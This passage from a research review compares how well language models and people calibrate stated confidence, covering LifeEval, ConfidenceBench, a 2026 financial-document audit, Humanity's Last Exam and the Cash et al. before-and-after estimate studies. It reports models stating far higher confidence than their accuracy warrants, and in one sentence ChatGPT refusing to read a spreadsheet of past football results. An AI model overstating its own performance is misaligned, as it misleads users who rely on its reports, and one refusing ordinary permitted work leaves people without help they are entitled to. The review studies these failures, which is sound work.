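Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. They defined difficulty as one minus the chance that the best possible guess is close enough. If a model's guesses are nearly the best possible, then:

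overconfidence ≈ stated confidence − (1 − difficulty)

A model that states the same confidence every time has a slope of 1, and a model that adjusts its confidence fully has a slope of 0. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so it stated about 80% whether the margin was one year or twenty. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05.

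Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public and probably in the training data. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check every answer for signs that the model had used specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from the Claude models or GPT-4o. Among answers with no such signs, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. However, these included only 35 to 45 answers each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, too few to say much about those models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative because it showed strong signs of using the tables in only one of 751 answers and still had an ECE of only 0.04.

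Reasoning models' advantage mostly disappears on other tasks. The two groups' average ECEs differ by less than 0.03 on SciQ, SAT-EN and BoolQ. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4, which the study counts as a reasoning model, had the worst ECE of all eleven models, at 0.45. LifeEval may suit reasoning models because they can estimate both the age and the probability from the same population statistics, while trivia questions come with no similar basis for calculation.

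Difficulty can also vary within a single question. In *GRACE*, a benchmark from 2025, each question is a series of increasingly easy clues, and people and models compete to answer correctly as early as possible. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (2026) used logic to establish which of two questions was easier, and found that models gave the easier one lower confidence 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error did not remove these contradictions. A model's confidence can therefore be about right on average and still be higher for the harder question in many pairs.

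### ConfidenceBench and the Brier score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions divide equally into four types. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions need precise calculation in several steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last type is "unknowable" and asks, for example, what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026.

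Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The main measure is the Brier score. A model that guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% would get:

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

The unknowable questions make up a quarter of the test, so a model that answered all the others correctly with full confidence, and stated its true chance of being right when guessing on these, would score about 0.047 overall.

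Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the table includes the score a model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. For a model with accuracy a, that score is a × (1 − a). If the model's actual score is lower, its stated confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its own accuracy | ECE |
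|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
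| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |

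Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, would have scored as well or slightly better by giving the same well-chosen confidence for every answer. Their successors do much better, and not only because they are more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a better Brier score (0.145, down from 0.183). From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by less than two points while ECE halved. From Opus 4.1 to 4.5, accuracy rose by seven points but ECE got slightly worse.

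Google's small models don't follow this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash but had by far the worst calibration in the study. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

The human baseline is a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the mathematics, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions, and had the lowest ECE in the study. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models had better Brier scores than the volunteer, but the difference is 0.002, and the models' scores varied by more than that between runs.

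On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, which is correct for a pure guess. But they were right far more often than that, so they were underconfident. The questions are probably less unknowable than their name suggests, because general knowledge makes some options more likely than others even for someone who has never seen the kiosk. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

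How refusals are counted also affects the scores. Some models, mainly from OpenAI and the Gemini 2.5 family, declined to quote from copyrighted books, and GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer to 18.7% of all questions. The researchers counted each such case as a random guess with 25% confidence. A refusal therefore receives an average penalty of 0.1875, far less than a confident wrong answer does.

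The results are less clear than ffrench-Constant and colleagues' conclusion that more reasoning broadly improves calibration. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. The scores at low and high effort varied by 0.010 to 0.016 between runs, so even the evidence for an improvement from low to standard effort is modest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had worse calibration with its extra-high reasoning setting. The study tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, using only events settled after the models' training data ended. Accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but the worst calibration error was about three times the best.

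### The September 2026 audit

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested the leading models from six companies on work like that of a junior financial analyst. Each model could search a folder of invented finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, such as whether a fund's rules allowed a certain purchase on a certain date. For each one, it gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. The folder held only the documents that contained the answer in the "clean" condition, and many irrelevant documents as well in the "buried" condition. Each model tried every question three times in each condition.

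Sánchez's main comparison covers only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. On these, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in both conditions but was right 83% of the time with the clean folder and 81% with the buried one. With the clean folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 94.5% and was right 94.8% of the time. With the buried one, it stated 93.5% and was right 88.9% of the time. When Fable 5 stated between 80% and 89%, it was right only 65% of the time.

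Sánchez also published the results for lower confidence figures, which makes it possible to calculate overconfidence across all answers that came with a figure.

| Model | Clean: stated / right | Overconfidence | Buried: stated / right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5% / 82.9% | 16 points | 97.7% / 78.9% | 19 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% / 85.2% | 15 points | 93.8% / 72.8% | 21 points |
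| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.6% / 82.9% | 13 points | 94.5% / 74.0% | 21 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 92.4% / 87.0% | 5 points | 85.1% / 74.0% | 11 points |
| Fable 5 | 91.8% / 89.4% | 2 points | 88.2% / 80.5% | 8 points |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 91.5% / 89.4% | 2 points | 88.9% / 81.1% | 8 points |

All six models became more overconfident when the evidence was harder to find, because their accuracy fell further than their confidence. LifeEval showed the same hard-easy pattern, but this test used much newer models and a more realistic task. GLM-5.3 was about as well calibrated as Fable 5, so the contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models doesn't fully describe the results.

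For some models, low stated confidence was a useful sign that an answer was wrong. With the buried folder, Qwen3.8-Max was wrong on all ten answers where it stated less than 60% confidence, and right on 93% of those where it stated 90% or more. GPT-5.6-sol almost never stated low confidence. With the clean folder, it stated at least 90% for all 123 answers, including the 21 that were wrong.

Imperfect marking probably inflated these figures. The marking program searched each answer for the expected text and rejected some correct answers that were written differently, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such variants, 46 of nearly 1,500 results changed from wrong to right. If those changes were spread evenly across the models, overconfidence would fall by about three points. That would eliminate the gap for Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 with the clean folder, but not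 the gaps of 13 points or more for the models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Two of the 41 questions also turned out to be faulty. Without them, the drop in accuracy between the two folders is statistically clear for only two of the six models. For these reasons, Sánchez declines to rank the models by accuracy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced a test of very hard academic questions that has become a common measure of progress. The leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page is one of the few places that publishes a calibration figure for many models in the same format. The exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and each model must state a confidence with its answer. The calibration figure resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps:

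RMS calibration error = square root of [sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (accuracy − mean confidence)²]

When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically had less than 10% accuracy and calibration errors above 80%. These figures were extreme partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This selection ensured that those models and others like them would have low accuracy, and that any that stayed confident would look badly overconfident. Later models have improved on these results, partly because the questions were not screened against them.

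Wrong answer keys add to the problem. According to the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly confirmed this, and Scale Labs has since announced a continually corrected version, HLE-Rolling.

A model can have a lower calibration error on this exam without being better at judging which of its answers are right. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared o1 with o3. o1 stated 93% confidence, got 8% right, and had a calibration error of 83%. o3 stated 55% confidence, got 20% right, and had an error of only 34%. But when the researchers replaced o3's confidence figures with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error rose only to 36%. o3's figures were spread across the whole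 scale, and a high figure did not indicate that the answer was right.

On GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems, o3 was right 97% of the time but stated only 84% confidence on average, while o1 stated 100%. Michael and colleagues also found o3 underconfident on all four of their ordinary question-answering sets. o3's average stated confidence fell from 84% on GSM8k to 55% on the hard test. It also depended on the prompt's wording, rising to 90% on GSM8k when Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence figure, although o3 gave no explanation.

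By late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The second had 46.5% and 20%, and the third had 46.4% and 51%. In August 2025, the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had a top accuracy of 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50%.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most accurate models, August 2025 | 18% | 60% |
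| Ten most accurate models with a calibration figure, late 2026 | 42% | 44% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points, but calibration error fell by only 16. If the models had stated the same confidence as before, the error would have fallen by about 24 points, so their average confidence must have risen. Higher confidence is reasonable for models that know more, but it means the lower error does not come from greater caution.

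Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence, which differs between models. For the four OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested, the estimate is within three points of the actual average. It works because nearly all the error on such a hard exam is overconfidence. The wiki article lists Scale's figures for several models in February 2026, and the last column gives the estimate for each.

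| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | about 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | about 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | about 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | about 91% |

By this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as confident as o1 and had a lower calibration error only because it got far more questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were less confident, but still far too confident. The same calculation gives a confidence of about 94% for the most accurate model of late 2026 and about 67% for the second most accurate, whose low calibration error therefore comes from lower confidence as well as accuracy.

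Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench, but it was among the most overconfident models in Sánchez's audit and on Humanity's Last Exam. Its calibration rank, like its overconfidence, depends on the test.

### More accurate or better calibrated?

Newer models are more accurate, but they are better calibrated only in some families and on some tests. The best evidence of a real improvement comes from ConfidenceBench, where recent Claude models improved by more than their accuracy can explain. On Humanity's Last Exam, higher accuracy explains all of the average fall in calibration error. In the audit, leading 2026 models with similar accuracy can still differ by more than ten points in overconfidence, so age alone is a poor guide to whether a model's stated confidence is trustworthy.

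There is little evidence on how well calibrated the latest models are. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 an accuracy of 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 59.1%, but doesn't report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the companies' own documents rarely report it either. A small forum project, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (2026), found Claude Sonnet 5 better calibrated than Sonnet 4.6. By ECE alone, the much older GPT-4o scored best, because its constant confidence happened to match its constant accuracy.

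Newer models may also be easier to correct. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested models on judging other texts, such as whether a summary was faithful to its source, and on stating their confidence in each verdict. One version of the prompt included a warning that the model had been overconfident and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. This version cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Models older than the later 2025 releases, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, became less accurate judges with these instructions, while newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept their accuracy.

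## People and chatbots estimating their scores before and after a task

Most of the tests so far measure confidence in one answer at a time. Cash and colleagues also asked for an estimate of the total score, and they gave the same tasks to people and chatbots. In three of their five studies, they asked for the estimate both before and after the task, to see whether either group's estimates improved.

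In the best-known result, Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had identified more than 14. Other chatbots did much better, and the chatbots were slightly more accurate than people overall by the researchers' main measure.

The researchers conducted every conversation manually through the chatbots' ordinary interfaces, using default settings and the best version then available for free. They collected the data between late 2023 and March 2025, so all the models are now several generations old.

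### Predicting football games and Oscar winners

In the football study, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard (Gemini's former name) predicted the same games as the 502 people, once a week for ten weeks. ChatGPT missed the last week because it refused to read the spreadsheet of past results.

In the second study, 106 people picked the winners of nine Oscars the day before the 2024 ceremony. Each category had five nominees, and participants saw film summaries, review scores and box-office figures. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did the same task 15 times each. The table gives all results as percentages of the games or categories.

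| | Right | Estimated | Average individual miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: people | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| Football: ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Football: Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |
| Oscars: people | 41% | 48% | 18 points |
| Oscars: ChatGPT-3.5 | 58% | 65% | 14 points |
| Oscars: Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68% | 68% | 9 points |

The last column shows what Cash and colleagues call calibration error. ChatGPT had a lower error than people on the football task, and Gemini had a lower error than people on the Oscars task. The other two comparisons showed no clear difference.

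These two studies have little data from chatbots, and repeating the Oscar task doesn't help much because all 15 chats predicted the same ceremony. If the favourites won that night, every chat that picked them benefited. Many upsets would have made the same estimates look badly overconfident.

### Three tasks with estimates before and after

The other three studies share a procedure:

1. The participant, human or chatbot, does a short practice round and sees the correct answers.
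2. The participant estimates how many answers will be right in the main round.
3. The participant does the main round without any feedback and states a confidence for each answer.
4. The participant estimates how many answers were right.

The first task resembles the drawing game Pictionary. Five amateur artists drew the same 25 words, with 20 seconds for each drawing. Participants guessed what one artist's sketches showed, with five sketches in the practice round and 20 in the main round. The 164 human participants had 15 seconds per sketch. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times.

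The second task was trivia about numbers that are hard to look up. In one question, participants learned that 522 baseball players hit at least one home run in the 2024 season, and had to decide whether more or fewer than 75 of them hit exactly one. (The answer is fewer, because 69 did.) The main round had 22 such questions. The participants were 110 people and four chatbots, each of which did the task 100 times. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

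For the third task, the researchers used unpublished data about a university they didn't name, so that nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged, for example, whether the women's basketball team had higher average grades than the men's. The main part had three rounds of ten questions, with separate score estimates for each round. Another 110 people took part, and ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 again did the task 100 times each.

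In all three studies, people earned a cent for each right answer and a bonus of five or ten cents for each accurate estimate. The table shows average scores and estimates. Overconfidence is the estimate minus the score, as a percentage of the number of questions.

| | Actual score | In-advance estimate | After-the-fact estimate | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
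| **Sketches (20)** | | | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 4 points | 2 points |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 4 points | 18 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 46 points | 67 points |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | −2 points | −8 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 22 points | 30 points |
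| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | −9 points | −5 points |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 7 points | 2 points |
| **University questions (30)** | | | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 8 points | 4 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 21 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 4 points | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | −1 point | 3 points |
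| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 13 points | 11 points |

ChatGPT's result in the sketch game may be more informative than Gemini's, which is the most extreme. ChatGPT played as well as people did and gave almost the same estimate beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimate slightly, while ChatGPT raised its own by nearly three sketches. ChatGPT had scored about as well as it predicted, so a model's estimate can rise even when it hasn't performed terribly.

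### Who improved after the task

After the task, people lowered their average estimate in all three studies, and so did Haiku in both studies that tested it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. Whether the change made the estimates more accurate depended on how the first estimate compared with the actual score.

Sonnet shows this most clearly. After the task, it raised its estimate by about one question in each study. In the trivia study, its first estimate had been two questions too low, so the increase brought it closer to its actual score. In the university study, its first estimate had been almost right, so the increase made it too high.

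People instead lowered their estimates after the task. This helped with the sketches and the university questions, where they had started too high. In the trivia study, their first estimate was about right and their second was too low, even below 11, the average score from tossing a coin for each question.

Cash and colleagues judge improvement by the average individual miss, here in numbers of questions.

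| | Sketches: before → after | Trivia: before → after | University: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

People's estimates clearly improved only in the sketch game. Their improvement in the university study was on the edge of statistical significance, and the small change in the trivia study could easily be chance. Of the ten results for chatbots, six got worse, three improved (two for Haiku and one for Sonnet) and one stayed the same.

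These changes vary a lot in size. Gemini's estimation error in the sketch game grew by more than four sketches, while ChatGPT's in the university study grew by less than a quarter of a question. Haiku's improvements were each less than half a question, and it still overestimated its score by 11 percentage points after the university questions.

### Whether the estimates follow the scores

Cash and colleagues interpret more accurate estimates after a task as learning from experience. But a participant could also become more accurate by lowering every estimate by the same amount, regardless of how the task went. If participants notice how they are doing, those with higher scores should also give higher estimates.

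The published results allow a rough check. For each group, the paper gives the standard deviation of the scores and of the estimates, and its statistical tests imply the standard deviation of the gap between them. These three figures determine the correlation r between estimates and scores:

(SD of gap)² = (SD of estimates)² + (SD of scores)² − 2 × r × (SD of estimates) × (SD of scores)

In the sketch game, people's estimates after the game had a correlation of about 0.37 with their actual scores, calculated from the standard deviations of the estimates (2.97), the scores (2.27) and the gap between them (3.00). For estimates made before the game, the correlation was about 0.30. People who did well therefore had some idea that they had done so, and they already had most of that idea after the practice round. For ChatGPT, the correlation was about 0.27 before the game and 0.21 after, but 30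 chats are too few to distinguish these figures.

In the two question-answering studies, the correlations between actual scores and the estimates made after the task were all between about −0.2 and 0.1, for people and for every chatbot. Haiku's estimates were no higher in the chats where it scored well. Its estimates improved after the task because it lowered them in general, and people's estimates on the university questions improved for the same reason.

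That is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge, because participants scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Random guessing on the 22 trivia questions would produce an average of 11 right with a standard deviation of 2.3, and participants averaged 11.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2. Their results on the university questions were just as close to guessing. Differences between participants were therefore mostly luck, and people cannot detect a lucky guess from how easy or hard a question felt. Only the sketch game fairly tested whether people knew how they had done, and only two chatbots played it.

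### The overall tally and the press coverage

Cash and colleagues compared how far individual chatbots' and people's estimates were, on average, from their actual scores. They made 24 comparisons across the five studies, counting estimates before and after a task separately. The chatbots were more accurate in 13 comparisons, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. Two of the 13 differences in the chatbots' favor were only marginally significant.

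Of the 13 comparisons in which chatbots were more accurate than people, eight involved Claude models, which were more accurate every time. ChatGPT and Gemini together were more accurate than people in five comparisons, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven.

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, Bittel wrote that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations" when asked afterwards how they had done. Haiku's estimates contradict this in both studies that included it, and Sonnet's became more accurate in one. Bittel does mention that Sonnet was less overconfident than the other chatbots. Neuroscience News ran the same text as *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*.

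Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* (2025) featured Gemini's sketch result but left out the tally and the Claude exceptions. It fairly says that models often raised their estimates after doing worse than predicted. This happened in six of the eight cases where a model fell short, and both exceptions were Haiku's. But the article opens by saying there is "a good chance AI is lying to you", and the study did not test for lying, which would require a model to have better information and hide it.

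Trotter (2025), in *Carnegie Mellon study exposes gaps in AI’s self-awareness*, drew the same contrast between people who reconsider and programs that overrate their performance. Cash gave a milder summary in the Psychonomic Society podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, saying that chatbots performed about the same as humans overall and that both tend to be overconfident.

### No feedback and no change in error rates

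In the main round, participants never learned which of their answers were wrong. Their estimates after the task therefore show whether a chatbot can judge its finished work without feedback, but not what it would do with a list of its mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tests this more directly by letting models build up a record of successes and failures.

Gemini's first estimate in the sketch game was as strange as its second, because the practice round included feedback. Gemini identified about 5% of the sketches in the main round. If the practice sketches were equally hard for it, there was about an 80% chance that it got all five wrong. After receiving the correct answers, it still predicted that it would identify half of the next 20.

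The researchers also did not vary how many errors a participant made. To show that errors raise confidence, they would have needed to give the same chatbot easier and harder versions of a task and find that its estimate rose more after the harder one. Their results show only that estimates can rise despite poor performance.

The correlations from the sketch game don't support the stronger claim that errors raise confidence. If they did, the estimates ChatGPT gave afterward should have been higher in the chats where it scored lower, but they were slightly higher where it scored better. Gemini's estimates afterward were somewhat higher in its worse chats, with a correlation of about −0.3, but the correlation was the same for the estimates it gave before the main round, when it had not yet made those errors.

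Between the two estimates, participants also stated their confidence in each answer, so any change could come from doing the task or from having just written down 20 or more confidence figures. A chatbot can reread those figures in the conversation and could add them up to produce its second estimate, without judging its answers again.

Newer models' confidence estimates don't always get worse after they answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models how confident they were in single answers, before and after giving them. The later estimates were usually better calibrated, though mostly only modestly. The largest gains were in mathematics, where the average ECE of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

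Kale's result doesn't contradict Gemini's or ChatGPT's results, because it concerns single answers rather than a total score after a long round. But it means that finishing a task doesn't necessarily make a model's estimate of its own performance less accurate.

### A hundred chats with one model

Cash and colleagues treat each chat as a separate participant, which they acknowledge is a problem. A hundred chats with ChatGPT-4o are one system doing the same task a hundred times. Its answers vary because it picks tokens partly at random, but its training and knowledge are the same each time. The three before-and-after studies cover only seven model versions from three companies.

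In the trivia study, ChatGPT's after-the-fact estimates varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.66 questions compared with 3.78. With so little variation, even a tiny difference can have a very low p-value. For example, ChatGPT's average miss on the university questions increased by only 0.23 questions, with a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the same version of ChatGPT would repeat the result on the same questions, but weak evidence about chatbots in general.

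ChatGPT-4o got 63% of the 22 trivia questions right. With so few questions, that figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, and running more chats with the same questions would not reduce this error. A different set of questions could have made ChatGPT's 15 points of overconfidence much larger or much smaller. The changes between the estimates made before and after the task are less affected because both estimates refer to the same score.

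Cash and colleagues point out that they compared average people with some of the best models, since weak models rarely reach the market. A comparison with experts in each subject might be fairer.

### Confidence in single answers

Cash and colleagues also used the confidence figures for single answers to compare discrimination, or how well people and chatbots separated their right answers from their wrong ones. In 28 comparisons of AUROC scores, which measure discrimination, the chatbots did better than people in 10, equally well in 14 and worse in four.

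AUROC scores were low in most of the studies, where 0.50 is chance. In the Oscar study, ChatGPT scored 0.75, while people and Gemini both scored 0.58. The sketch game was the only study in which everyone did fairly well, with 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. People and ChatGPT also tended to be confident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.88. In the trivia study, people scored 0.50, while the chatbots ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet. On the university questions, every group scored between 0.52 and 0.58.

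Gemini's 0.74 is remarkable given that it overestimated its sketch score by 13. It was usually more confident about the few sketches it got right than about the rest, so its confidence ratings contained some useful information that its total estimate did not reflect. The 0.74 is uncertain, however, because it is based on only about 28 right answers in 600 attempts.

These scores pool all the answers from a group, which puts people at a disadvantage because they use the confidence scale differently. If one person says 60% when fairly sure and another says 80% when guessing, their pooled confidence tracks accuracy poorly, even if each tends to be more confident in their own correct answers. Pooling affects a chatbot less because it uses the scale in much the same way in every chat. When the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each participant and then averaged the results, people's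 score on the university questions rose from 0.52 to 0.57, level with Gemini and ahead of the two Claude models.

### Why two studies disagree about people

Cash and colleagues concluded that people and chatbots judge themselves about equally well, but Sun and colleagues found that people were far less overconfident than any model they tested. The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different things.

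Sun and colleagues subtracted average accuracy from average confidence, so people who were too confident and people who were not confident enough cancelled each other out. Cash and colleagues' tally uses the distance between each individual's estimate and score, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. Suppose two people both score 12, and one estimates 8 and the other 16. Their average estimate is right, so they are not overconfident as a group, but each is off by four. A chatbot that always scores 12 and always estimates 15 is off by three on both measures. It therefore does worse than the two people on Sun and colleagues' measure but better on Cash and colleagues'.

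People's estimates vary widely, so the second measure penalizes them heavily. In the trivia study, people's average advance estimate was within half a question of their average score, while ChatGPT's was more than three questions too high. But individual estimates missed by an average of 3.51 questions for people and 3.39 for ChatGPT, which the tally counts as a tie. It counts Haiku as more accurate than people, although Haiku overestimated its score by an average of 1.6 questions.

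Luck also widens the gap between each person's estimated and actual scores. Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment answered only ten questions each. Someone who had a 66% chance of getting each question right, and knew it, would still misestimate their score by about 12 percentage points on average because scores on ten questions vary so much. These participants were overconfident by only 4 points, but their estimates would look much less accurate on Cash and colleagues' measure.

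If we rescore the 24 comparisons by how far each group's average estimate was from its average score, the same data reverse the published tally. The chatbots come closer than people in seven comparisons, are practically level in two and are further off in 15. This rescoring ignores statistical significance, and some of the differences are small.

The two papers' results largely agree when compared on Sun and colleagues' measure. People's overconfidence ranged from −8 to 8 percentage points across Cash and colleagues' five studies and was 4 points in Sun and colleagues' study. GPT-4o was overconfident by 15 and 22 points in the two estimates it made after the task in Cash and colleagues' work, and by 26 points on the questions that Sun and colleagues also gave to people.

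The choice of models explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. Sun and colleagues tested only GPT and Llama models, while in the other study only the Claude models consistently beat people. The kind of estimate may matter too. GPT-4o estimated after its trivia round that it had answered 78% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence in single answers was 94% in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different questions, but an estimate of a total can be lower than the sum of the confidence figures for single answers, as the worked example at the start showed.

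Differences in how the studies treated people probably matter less. Sun and colleagues used a different payment scheme and left out some participants. Cash and colleagues gave participants practice with feedback, which may have helped both people and chatbots make a realistic first estimate.

A later comparison is closer to Sun and colleagues' result. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, asked 87 Japanese speakers 20 general-knowledge questions about Japan, such as which lake is the largest. Each question came in open-ended, two-option and four-option formats. GPT-4 answered the same questions 87 times. The participants and GPT-4 both rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after each answer.

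| Format | People: stated / right | Overconfidence | GPT-4: stated / right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 72% / 73% | −1 point | 95% / 87% | 8 points |
| Four options | 70% / 73% | −3 points | 97% / 88% | 9 points |
| Open-ended | 56% / 52% | 4 points | 93% / 78% | 15 points |

GPT-4 was more accurate, but people's average confidence was closer to their accuracy in every format. From the two-option to the open-ended questions, people's accuracy fell by 21 points and their confidence by 16, while GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 points and its confidence by 2. On open-ended questions, people's confidence was also much lower for wrong answers (36%) than for right ones (74%), while GPT-4's was 85% for wrong answers and 96% for right ones.

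People and GPT-4 were more evenly matched in discrimination. Their AUROC scores did not differ significantly on the two-option questions (0.70 for people and 0.73 for GPT-4) or the open-ended ones (0.81 and 0.78). With four options, people scored 0.76 and GPT-4 only 0.40, which is worse than chance, because GPT-4 was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. GPT-4 typically got only two or three of the 20 questions wrong per run, so a few misleading questions could have produced this result.

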